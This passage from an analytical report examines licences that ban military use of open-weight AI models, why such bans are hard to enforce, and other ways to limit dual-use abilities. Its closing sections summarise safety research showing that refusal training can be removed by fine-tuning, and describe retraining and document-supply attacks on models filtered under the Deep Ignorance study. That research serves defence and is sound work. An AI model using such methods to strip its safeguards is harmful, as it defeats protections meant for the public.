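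They were aware of dual use, and pointed out that similar model designs can find cancer in a mammogram and classify buildings and people from an unmanned vehicle. But the sample clauses they based on an ethical declaration and on IBM's fact sheets about its models do not mention armies. Most of the clauses based on the fact sheets follow from a model's weaknesses. IBM had trained a weather model only on data from the north-eastern United States, so the sample clause forbids forecasts for anywhere else. An object detector performed poorly in bad light, so its clause forbids use in law enforcement, security or surveillance. Developers could drop such clauses once the model improved. A ban on military use usually comes from the developer's values, so improving the model would give that developer more reason to keep the ban.

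These licences are called Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs. Most require copies, including fine-tuned versions, to carry the same restrictions, because otherwise anyone could avoid a ban by fine-tuning the model and passing on the result without conditions. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known family, OpenRAIL, whose licences let people use, change and distribute a model freely as long as they pass on the list of forbidden uses.

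If a university fine-tunes an OpenRAIL model to translate Swahili and a company then shrinks the result to fit on a phone, the company may charge for its version and keep its methods secret, but it must impose the original use restrictions on its customers. Copyleft licences such as the GPL also apply to later copies, but they protect users' permissions, so they can conflict with OpenRAIL's restrictions. McDuff and colleagues warn that a developer whose project includes GPL code may be unable to release it under an OpenRAIL licence. They also think a project combining parts under several responsible AI licences would most likely have to follow the strictest restrictions.

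### The first licences and armies

BLOOM, which the BigScience workshop released in July 2022, was the first large language model under a RAIL. Hugging Face coordinated the workshop's more than 1,000 researchers, who trained the model on a French public supercomputer. A volunteer working group on legal and ethical questions, including Contractor, drafted the licence. They based its 13 forbidden uses on the model's documented limits and on an ethical charter that the workshop had adopted. These include breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether somebody will commit a crime. The licence does not mention armies or weapons, so an army may use the model for any lawful purpose that the licence does not forbid.

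McDuff and colleagues compared BLOOM's licence with six others and sorted their 77 clauses into 22 types. Almost all the licences had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Only three had clauses on military use: the licence of Meta's Llama 2, the Allen Institute's ImpACT licences, and the licence of GRID, a platform for programming robots. BLOOM's licence had none, and neither did two other RAIL licences, one for code models and one for academic papers, or the licence of the language model Falcon.

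McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four people who had released AI projects under such licences. One, a roboticist, wanted terms against destroying people and property because a robot can do this directly. Another said that licensing was "not our expertise" and that the team lacked the resources to adapt a licence. Developers without that expertise or those resources tend to adopt an existing licence unchanged, so theirs has the same omissions.

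McDuff and colleagues counted 209 repositories under RAILs on Hugging Face in September 2022, about 1% of those with a licence. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24%, which made RAILs second to Apache 2.0 by number of repositories but fourth by downloads. Much of this growth came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022. Its licence was adapted from BLOOM's and required anyone who published a fine-tuned version to keep the restrictions.

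Another 3,566 repositories used Llama 2's licence, so RAILs covered about 92% of the restricted models in the count. Most models with use restrictions in early 2024 therefore probably did not forbid military use. The same group's 2025 count implies about 78,000 restricted models, roughly 70% more than in January 2024, but their share of all licensed models had halved.

### Llama's ban and Meta's exceptions

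Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that incorporates a separate acceptable use policy. The policy barred activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, whose sponsorship had divided the NixOS project earlier that year. Clegg did not mention Llama's ban on military use in the announcement, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. Some of his examples were close to office work, such as Oracle's use of Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents. But Scale AI was fine-tuning the model to help plan operations and identify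 adversaries' vulnerabilities, which is hard to describe as anything but preparation for warfare.

Clegg's main argument was that the world would settle on one open standard for AI models, as it had with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part, and that this standard should be American rather than Chinese. He added that open-source systems had supported the US armed forces for decades. Supporters of military use could also call the original policy crude, since it did not distinguish a mechanic repairing a transport plane from an officer choosing targets.

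Meta extended the exception to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in late 2024. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. One reason armies want such models, according to Kaplan's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, is that they can download Llama, run it on secure networks and fine-tune it on secret data without sending anything to an AI company. By then Meta had a business interest too, because it was developing wearable equipment for US soldiers with Anduril.

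Meta's policy for Llama 4, from April 2025, still prohibited military use and warfare, so permission depended on who the user was. Kaplan's list covered the Italian army but not the armies of Ukraine or Poland, even though Poland belongs to NATO, because it named NATO's institutions and only some of its members. Developers who oppose all military use could no longer rely on the policy, nor could those who believe that any country under attack should have the same tools. Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider adding other countries "in consultation with the US government", which gave the US a say in which armies could use the model.

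### DeepSeek and the Allen Institute drop their bans

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, based its first model licence on the OpenRAIL texts and added a line forbidding "military use in any way". The ban still applied to DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. A month later the company released R1, its first widely known reasoning model, under the MIT licence, which has no such ban. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, credit R1 with leading many Chinese developers to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 in 2025.

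DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. V3's licence required anyone else who did this to keep its ban on military use, but DeepSeek could drop the ban because a licensor is not bound by the terms it sets for users. The original V3 weights kept the old terms, but an army could download R1 instead. When a model developer drops a ban in this way, the old restriction stays on weights that fewer people want each month, whereas users of ordinary software can avoid a new ban by staying on the last open version.

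In 2023 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit research institute, went further than most with its ImpACT licences for models and data, which sorted releases into low, medium and high risk. Users could distribute and build on low-risk releases. The medium and high tiers limited distribution, and the high tier also limited derivatives. According to McDuff and colleagues, the terms covered military weapons, nuclear weapons technology and military surveillance, including research on surveillance. The institute applied the medium tier to Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models. In 2024 it moved Dolma to an open data licence that requires only attribution, and released its OLMo models under Apache 2.0.

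A ban on research is an unusually strong restriction for a dataset that the institute meant for researchers. For example, a university group studying how to hide from surveillance drones could have broken the licence without working for an army.

### MiniMax brings its ban back

MiniMax released its first open-weight language model in January 2025 under a licence that forbade users to "in any way associate with any military purpose". It dropped the ban within months by releasing its next model, M1, under Apache 2.0, according to systems-analysis.ru. The ban returned in slightly narrower words with M2.5 in February 2026. Users must not "Assist with, engage in or otherwise support any military purpose", and anyone who distributes the model or a product that uses it must include the agreement (MiniMax, 2026). The licences of M2.7 and M3, both from 2026, contain the same sentence.

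These licences don't define "military purpose", but the wording is broad. Read literally, it forbids an army field hospital from using the model and a missile maker from using it to schedule deliveries. "Otherwise support" might also cover the haulage firm that carries the missile parts. The clause makes no exception for any country, so it applies to both the Chinese and American armies. MiniMax gave no reason in the licence for the ban.

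M2.7's licence caused an argument on Hugging Face, though mainly about commercial use. The licence prohibited commercial use without MiniMax's written permission, and a user complained that six hours before the release the company had been offering much more reasonable terms. Ryan Lee, who answered for MiniMax, wrote there that there had been "real internal disagreement over whether this project should be open-sourced at all". He called the licence the best outcome he could get, and conceded that the company should not have described it as a "modified MIT license". He said MiniMax wanted control over commercial hosting because other companies were running badly compressed copies of its models under its name, and people who tried them blamed MiniMax.

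One user did object to the military clause because it conflicts with the GPL and, in that user's view, would make M2.7 useless for contributing to most free software. The user worried that the model's restrictions might also apply to code it writes. Using M2.7 to fix a package in Nixpkgs, which Anduril uses, might then count as supporting a military purpose. This reading seems unlikely when the person only wanted to fix a bug, but the licence does not rule it out, and a project with cautious lawyers might prefer to avoid the question.

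Lee asked users to tell him about clauses that blocked legitimate uses. M3's licence is much looser on commerce. Companies whose products earn up to $20 million a year only have to notify MiniMax and display the model's name, while those earning more need permission. Users thanked the team on the MiniMax page for listening, although one found the definition of commercial use as ambiguous as before. The wording of the military ban did not change. Most of the people in these discussions ran the model at home or wanted to sell software they had written with it, so the commercial terms affected them directly but the military clause did not.

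### The terms in late 2026

The table compares the terms of some of the best-known open-weight models. "Allowed" means the licence has no clause about military use, so armies have the same rights as everyone else.

| Model | Licence | Military use | Main commercial limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax Community License | Forbidden | Permission needed for products earning over $20 million a year |
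| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 License | Allowed if lawful | Separate agreement for large companies that host the model for others |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen Community License 1.0 | Allowed if lawful | Separate licence for hosting companies and sellers of AI work assistants |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Allowed | None |
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | Allowed | None |
| Google's current Gemma models | Apache 2.0 | Allowed | None |
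| Meta's Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Allowed | None |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | Allowed | None |

Brand and Lambert noticed that in 2026 Google and Meta switched from custom licences to Apache 2.0, while the leading Chinese companies, which had used permissive licences the year before, added conditions. Nearly all of the new conditions protect revenue. Moonshot's K2 licence of July 2025 only required very large businesses to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). The K3 licence also requires companies that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months.

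These terms favour armies. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence exempts internal use from its commercial conditions, and it defines internal use as any use that does not make the model or its outputs available to third parties. A defence ministry that runs K3 on its own computers needs no agreement with Moonshot and only has to obey the law, while a cloud company that offers the same model to schools may have to negotiate. The Qwen licence has a similar exemption. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, requires hosting companies in groups with more than $10 billion in revenue to pass its security review before they use GLM-5.3 commercially, and it decides what the review covers.

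Alibaba uses both approaches. It released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0 and the largest version under a custom licence, which requires hosting companies and sellers of AI work assistants to get a separate licence if they earn more than $50 million in twelve months. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) gives Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000 models built on Qwen by others. That is several times the number of models with use restrictions in the 2025 count, so Alibaba's decision not to forbid military use probably affects far more models than MiniMax's decision to forbid it.

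Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, in August 2026. Its Apache licence removed the system of exceptions for approved allies, so the Ukrainian, American and Russian armies may all use it on the same terms. Meta's larger models may not come on those terms. In October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model as built for coding and agentic work. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that it had received extra safety training and had met the thresholds of Meta's internal risk framework.

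### Who decides

NixOS contributors eventually won a say over sponsors, but no one outside Meta had a vote when the company opened Llama to the US armed forces with a blog post. Meta employees may well have argued about the decision, as MiniMax's did about M2.7, but outsiders usually learn of such arguments only if someone like Lee describes them.

Outsiders have little leverage over a model's terms. Volunteers cannot go on strike, because the company doesn't depend on them to train the next version. They can fine-tune a copy, but if the licence is MiniMax's, the copy must keep the ban on military use. Under Apache 2.0 they can add a ban to their own version, but armies can still download the original. Users can choose another model. Lee worried that a backlash would strengthen the colleagues who had opposed releasing M2.7, and one user replied that the uncertain terms might drive people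 to other models. This pressure works on terms that inconvenience users, but it would work on military terms only if many users cared enough about them to switch.

Some AI projects depend less on one company. In BigScience, researchers could join the working groups that wrote the licence and the charter, though there was no general vote of users on the text. BigScience was a temporary workshop, so BLOOM has no company behind it that might grant an army an exception or quietly change its policy. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers that formed online in 2020 and later became a non-profit institute, released its GPT-J and GPT-NeoX language models under Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions.

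These two communities disagreed about restrictions in general, but neither forbade military use. The bans came from Meta, DeepSeek, MiniMax and the Allen Institute, whose managers could impose or lift one without persuading a large, divided group. The sample is small, but it fits what happened in open-source software. Lerna's short-lived clause came from a few core developers, while the NixOS community still has no general rule on weapons makers after years of argument.

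Many developers use PyTorch to train and run models. Meta created the software and in 2022 handed it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation. Member companies sit on the board that manages the money, while individual maintainers decide what goes into the code. The licence is permissive, so Meta could add a military ban to its own copy, but it would need others to agree before adding one to the official version. Meta's policy barred most of the world's armies from using Llama, but they could all still use PyTorch, which Meta had used to build it.

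A company could give outsiders some power over its licences without going as far as a foundation. Patience (2026) reports in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that Meta announced an independent board structure for model releases alongside Muse Glimmer. Whether the board limits Meta will depend on whether it can overrule the company and whether it deals with licence terms or only with safety. Contractor and colleagues went further, suggesting that people whose work supplies the training data, such as Wikipedia's contributors or programmers who publish code on GitHub, could vote on parts of the licence or help draft it.

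Such a vote would be hard to organise. Nobody has a list of everyone whose writing went into a large language model, and the people on it would disagree about armies at least as much as NixOS contributors do. Wikipedia's contributors have already licensed their articles for reuse, so a company doesn't have to offer them a vote to get the text. A vote would be easier for a project with a small, known group of data contributors. For example, a few hundred volunteers who record their voices for a speech model could vote, before training starts, on whether armies may use it.

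## Can a use restriction on model weights be enforced?

Suppose the volunteers who record their voices for a speech model vote to ban military use, and the project writes the ban into the model's licence. To enforce it, the project would have to discover that an army is using the model and work out which unit or contractor is responsible. It would then need a legal right that the user has violated, a court with power over that user, and a remedy with some practical effect. Enforcement fails if any step fails, so if each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed only about a third of the time.

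The chances of enforcing a use restriction are probably much lower when the weights are on an army's own computers. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, found no developer that had gone to court over such terms. Their 2024 paper, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, concludes that developers and governments should not rely on these restrictions.

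### ChatBIT

The best-known breach of a military ban came to light in November 2024. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, described a paper from that June by six researchers at three Chinese institutions. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering commanders' questions. They wrote that they would later explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Reuters identified the model as Llama 2, but the release date it gave, February 2023, is that of the first Llama.

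Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) quotes a later statement in which the company called the alleged role of one outdated model "irrelevant", given how much China was spending on AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers fine-tuned a model that Meta had already trained on a vast amount of text, and fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch.

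Meta could do little else, because a copy of the weights on a computer in Beijing runs without contacting the company, which could not disable or recall it. The practical harm may have been small. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether it had entered service. But ChatBIT was not the only case. Two researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare, and another paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing".

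By 2025 the Chinese armed forces had less need of Llama, because DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT licence, which does not ban military use. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology and could drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Reuters had also seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Tenders and product launches show what an army wants to buy, which may differ from what it has in service. If a PLA unit used a MiniMax model that came with a military ban, MiniMax would have to act against its own country's army to enforce the ban, which is hard to imagine.

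### Finding out

The public learned of ChatBIT because its makers published a paper about it. A weapons laboratory that doesn't publish can run the same model on an offline network, and the developer will probably never know.

Open-source projects usually find licence violations through automated code scanning, manual review or public reports. McDuff and colleagues point out that scanning may detect a restricted model in a program but is much worse at detecting how people use it. They call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking" and suggest two technical aids and a public place to report violations.

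Fingerprints and watermarks can help a developer identify its model. To fingerprint a model, the developer trains it to give a peculiar answer to a secret question, then puts that question to any chatbot it suspects of being a copy. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that the developer can detect in a long enough text. Fingerprints require the developer to question the chatbot, and watermarks require it to see the text. The developer can do both with a product on public sale but not with a system on a military network. Watermarks are also weaker with open weights, because the software that runs the model often adds the pattern, and users can switch to other software. Even a successful test would only identify the model, and the developer would still have to prove a military purpose.

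There may be little demand for tools that look specifically for military use. McDuff and colleagues ran a website where developers could generate a licence from a list of use restrictions. People generated 308 licences between March 2024 and May 2025, excluding obvious tests. Clauses on disinformation were among the most popular, while those on warfare and on injury or death were among the least. McDuff and colleagues suspect that people struggle to imagine how a text generator could kill anyone, and expect such clauses to become more popular as more robots use AI.

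### Who owns a set of numbers?

Open-source licences work because authors own the copyright in their code, so anyone who breaks a condition loses permission to copy it, as in the model railway case. Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers own a copyright in model weights. The US Copyright Office protects only works by human authors, who must have had creative control over them. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process then sets billions of numbers. The Office has compared people who prompt an image generator to clients instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits model training. American copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

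There is a reasonable argument that copyright protects weights. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people do not write or read it directly, and somebody who downloads weights copies the whole file, not just a functional part of it. Henderson and Lemley reply that weights, unlike object code, are not a translation of something a person wrote.

Developers could rely on other copyright claims, but these are weak. They could claim the selection of training data as their own creative work, but they gather most of it automatically, and the United States has no separate right in databases. They could argue that the model has memorised works they own, but that argument would help the writers and artists who are suing them for copying. Copyright probably protects the program that runs the model, but users can replace it with another.

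No developer had brought a test case when Henderson and Lemley wrote, so all this is a prediction. If they are right, Llama and MiniMax M3 are closer to open source in practice than under the terms of their licences.

### Contract as the fallback

A developer without a copyright can still sue for breach of contract. People who click to accept Meta's terms before downloading Llama from an official page have probably made a contract with the company. But federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and American courts disagree about when this rule, known as pre-emption, blocks a contract claim.

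In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. The Second Circuit has been stricter, and in 2022 it rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court thought its contract claim tried to control copying, which copyright law governs. A federal judge in California went further in 2024, rejecting claims by X, the social network, against a company that had collected public posts from its site. The judge thought X was using its terms to set up a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted.

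A ban on military use should survive these objections better than a ban on copying, because it restricts what people do with the model. In the World of Warcraft case, the game maker's claim of copyright infringement failed because the rule at issue also restricted use rather than copying. A developer that bans military use therefore has a better chance of enforcing the ban under contract law than under copyright law, even if courts decide that copyright protects weights.

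A contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a university downloads Llama and passes a copy to a military institute, only the university has promised Meta anything. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. They also doubt that a developer could recover much for a breach, because it would have to prove its losses.

AI companies have a reason not to sue over licence breaches. They train their models on text from other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, so a ruling that such terms are binding could help website owners who object. Good test cases existed, because the standard licences for the image generator Stable Diffusion prohibit harassing people, and many users have made fake sexual images of real people with open image models. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a model developer,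 sued the owners of websites that offered this.

### How terms get lost

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often licence terms disappear between a model and the software that uses it. They collected the licences of 1.6 million models up to April 2025 and chose the 9,112 with more than 20 likes. They searched GitHub for Python files that named one of these models, and analysed the code to check that it loaded the model instead of just mentioning it in a comment. They then compared each model's licence with the software's.

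Of 362,424 links between a model and a piece of software, 35.5% broke the model's licence by the study's rules. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence, the group that includes most use restrictions, and the software had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the software that used models with machine-learning licences had a machine-learning licence itself.

The 35.5% probably overstates how often anyone did something a court would punish. Software that loads Llama by name usually doesn't contain the weights. Each user's computer downloads them from Hugging Face, where Meta's terms are displayed. Jewitt and colleagues still count a conflict because these licences commonly require software built on the model to include the original terms, even if its own code is under another licence. The rate fell to 3.2% under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't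 account for AI licences. They also found that choosing a different licence for the software could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts.

Still, the missing terms mean that an arms company could break a military ban without knowing. An engineer who installs a program under the MIT licence has no reason to suspect a restriction on military use, and a lawyer checking the company's software licences would not find one either.

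The problem is more serious when people fine-tune a model and publish the result, because the new version does contain the weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced model families among two million models on Hugging Face. When a fine-tuned version's licence differed from its parent's, it tended to have changed from a restrictive licence, such as those of Llama, Gemma and OpenRAIL, to a permissive or copyleft one. The study infers that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of being sued. An army that downloads one of these relabelled versions has not agreed to the original ban.

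Much of this may be carelessness. The MIT and Apache licences require little more than keeping the licence text and the copyright notice, which takes almost no effort. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8% of the models labelled with such a licence did not include its full text. Where a model did come with the text and the notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. People who drop a copyright notice are unlikely to take more care with use restrictions.

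### Gates and takedowns

A gated release, which makes users identify themselves or accept terms before they download a model, helps with two steps of enforcement, identifying the user and showing that they agreed to the terms. But people can give false names, and the gate applies only to downloads from the official page.

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for access, and within about two weeks copies were circulating freely online. According to Henderson and Lemley, the company sent takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies, but eventually gave up as the model spread and recipients began to contest the notices. Such a notice is a claim of copyright infringement, so it depends on there being copyright in the weights, which Henderson and Lemley doubt.

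Platforms don't need a copyright to remove a model, because they can apply their own rules. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face blocked a model in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, had fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a forum notorious for far-right hatred. His bot posted there more than 30,000 times, and he then uploaded the model, called GPT-4chan, for anyone to download. Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the tools that let people try it with a click. The company had no policy for such a case, and its staff eventually blocked access altogether.

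Hugging Face acted within days and without a court. But blocking a model stops only future downloads from that site, and people who already have a copy keep it. It would not have stopped ChatBIT, whose makers could use their version without uploading it. Removal works best against people who want an audience, such as Kilcher, or a company that openly offers a version of Llama for choosing targets.

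### Courts and remedies

If a developer does find a military user and has a legal right to assert, the outcome depends mostly on who the user is.

| Who breaks the ban | Where the developer could sue | What it might win |
|---|---|---|
| US armed forces | Court of Federal Claims | Money, but no order to stop |
| US contractor with the government's authorisation or consent | Court of Federal Claims, against the government | Money, but no order to stop |
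| US company using the model for its own purposes | Ordinary court | An order to stop and damages, if it has a valid claim |
| Chinese military institute | An American court whose orders China could ignore, or a Chinese court | Probably nothing |
| Anyone who got a copy without the terms | Ordinary court, for copyright infringement only | Nothing, if weights are not protected |

For copyright claims, the rows on the US government follow from section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, which also governed the German software company's suit against the US Navy. It entitles copyright owners to "reasonable and entire compensation", so the government can use what it needs and pay afterwards. A developer that objects to war would want to prevent the use, and payment afterwards does not do that.

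MiniMax would be better placed than most developers to claim compensation. If the US Air Force ran its M3 model, the company could cite the commercial licences it requires from large businesses as evidence of what the use was worth. The lorry program's developers charge nobody, so they could not point to any such licences. But section 1498 compensates owners for infringement, so MiniMax could not use that section if weights are not protected by copyright. It would then have to sue for breach of contract and prove that somebody with authority to bind the Air Force had accepted its terms.

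A private company that chose the model itself remains the most promising target, as with ordinary software.

### A supplier that can refuse

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can enforce use restrictions much more easily, because it can see what customers ask for and close their accounts. In January 2024, OpenAI did not need a lawsuit to ban a developer who had used its technology to build a bot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for the US presidency, for a group that supported him. Henderson and Lemley note that such monitoring can intrude on customers' privacy, and that it is unclear how much of it companies do.

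The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested use restrictions on a military customer. Anthropic, an American AI company, supplies its Claude models as a hosted service. It sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). After Anthropic declined to relax the prohibitions in its contract, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 law on procurement security.

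On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

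Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

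Anthropic's restrictions had an effect, because the Pentagon could not get Claude without them. But the government could punish the company for insisting on them, and it can buy from a competitor with fewer objections. The dispute also gives armies a good reason to prefer open weights. A supplier cannot alter or withdraw a model that an army runs on its own machines, which largely removes the risk that worried the court's majority. Meta makes a similar pitch for Llama as a model that governments can run on secure networks. As hosted companies get better at enforcing their restrictions, open-weight models will look more attractive to the customers they refuse.

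### Do unenforceable terms still work?

Supporters of use restrictions can accept most of this and still want them. Companies with something to lose may obey a ban they could probably defeat in court, because defending a lawsuit is expensive. Henderson and Lemley accept that terms may have this effect on corporate users. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel they should keep contracts even when the law would not enforce them. AI researchers also tend to take terms seriously. One reportedly resigned from Google because he believed it had trained a model on ChatGPT's output, though Google denied it.

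The best evidence that a ban on military use deterred anyone is that Meta made exceptions to its own. If American defence contractors had been willing to ignore Llama's policy, Meta would have had little need to announce in November 2024 that they could use the model. This evidence is weak, because some contractors may have used Llama quietly before then, and the announcement also supported Meta's argument that open models are good for American security. But it suggests that the ban deterred Lockheed Martin more than it deterred China's Academy of Military Science.

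A ban that only the law-abiding respect serves people who want to keep AI out of war poorly, because it changes which armies use a model and favours those whose suppliers don't worry about American courts. It makes more sense for a developer who mainly wants to avoid taking part, since the developer hasn't helped a contractor that respects the ban. A ban could also establish a norm that other developers and buyers follow, but so far DeepSeek and the Allen Institute have dropped their bans, and Meta has released a newer model without one.

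The terms can also deter legitimate researchers. Meta's September 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 forbids users to deliberately circumvent or remove its safety measures, and Henderson and Lemley point out that the licence has no exception for good-faith research. A university group that wanted to test how easily an army could remove those measures would have to break the licence, and its lawyers might well advise against it.

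## How else can dual-use abilities in open-weight models be limited?

A licence is meant to control what people do with a model after they have it. Developers and governments can also act earlier, by limiting what the model can do or by stopping people from downloading it. With open weights, the early decisions matter most because nobody can undo a release.

### Whether and when to release

A developer can keep the weights private. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that the leading American labs have traditionally done this. They sell access to models on their own servers instead. A developer can also release a model in stages or delay its release. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version, and looked for signs of misuse in between. In July 2025 it postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight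 language model since GPT-2, to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that weights can't be pulled back once they are out.

Delaying the release of a model's weights leaves the dangerous ability in the model but gives other people time to prepare. Suppose a new model is very good at finding security flaws in software. If only a hosted version exists for six months, software companies can use it to find and fix many of their own flaws before attackers can download anything as good. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls such a period an adaptation buffer. It helps less with biology, where defences such as vaccines usually take longer than six months to develop.

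Some proposals would widen access to a model in steps, each depending on evidence. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published a plan called *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. As SmarterX, a marketing blog, summarises it, the company first offers a model through a monitored service and widens access, up to a full release, only when the evidence supports it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of openness, chosen by demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. Full release is the hardest step to judge, because how customers behave when the company is watching and can close their accounts is little guide to what people will do with copies they can retrain in private.

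A developer can also release a weaker model and keep its best one private. This limits what the public can do only while other developers' open models are no stronger than the one it releases. If a Chinese company has already published the weights of a better model, an American company can't keep that model's abilities from the public by withholding its own, though it may still have good reasons not to release an even stronger one.

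Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This is a weak safeguard for open-weight models because, as *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out, users can often easily remove it. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, and a small amount of further training can undo the refusals. Researchers have therefore tried to keep that knowledge out of the model.

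### *Deep Ignorance*

The most thorough public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's body for testing AI models) and other institutions. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed.

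The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms that often appear in dangerous biology. Most documents contained few or none and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, an AI model read the rest and decided which to remove. Filtering by terms alone would have removed a good deal of harmless medical text, and having a model read everything would have taken a lot of computing. Together, the two stages added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

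O'Brien, Casper and colleagues could not ask the models to make a weapon, so they tested them on exam questions about related biology instead. The filtered models scored roughly the same as random guessing on the hardest questions, and did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing material. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps of such retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of biothreat text. An attacker would need a lot of specialist text to retrain a model that much, and somebody who can collect it already has much of what the filter removed.

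The filtered models could still use the missing facts when the researchers supplied them in the prompt, as a search tool would. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects reduced this weakness, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it knows, but the study used small models, so it could not measure how often this would happen. Filtering must also happen before training, so it cannot limit models that people have already downloaded.

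### Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model of DNA. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released it in February 2025 with partners including Nvidia, and published the weights, code and training data. The model learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of life. It can write new sequences that resemble natural ones and predict whether a mutation is likely to be harmful.

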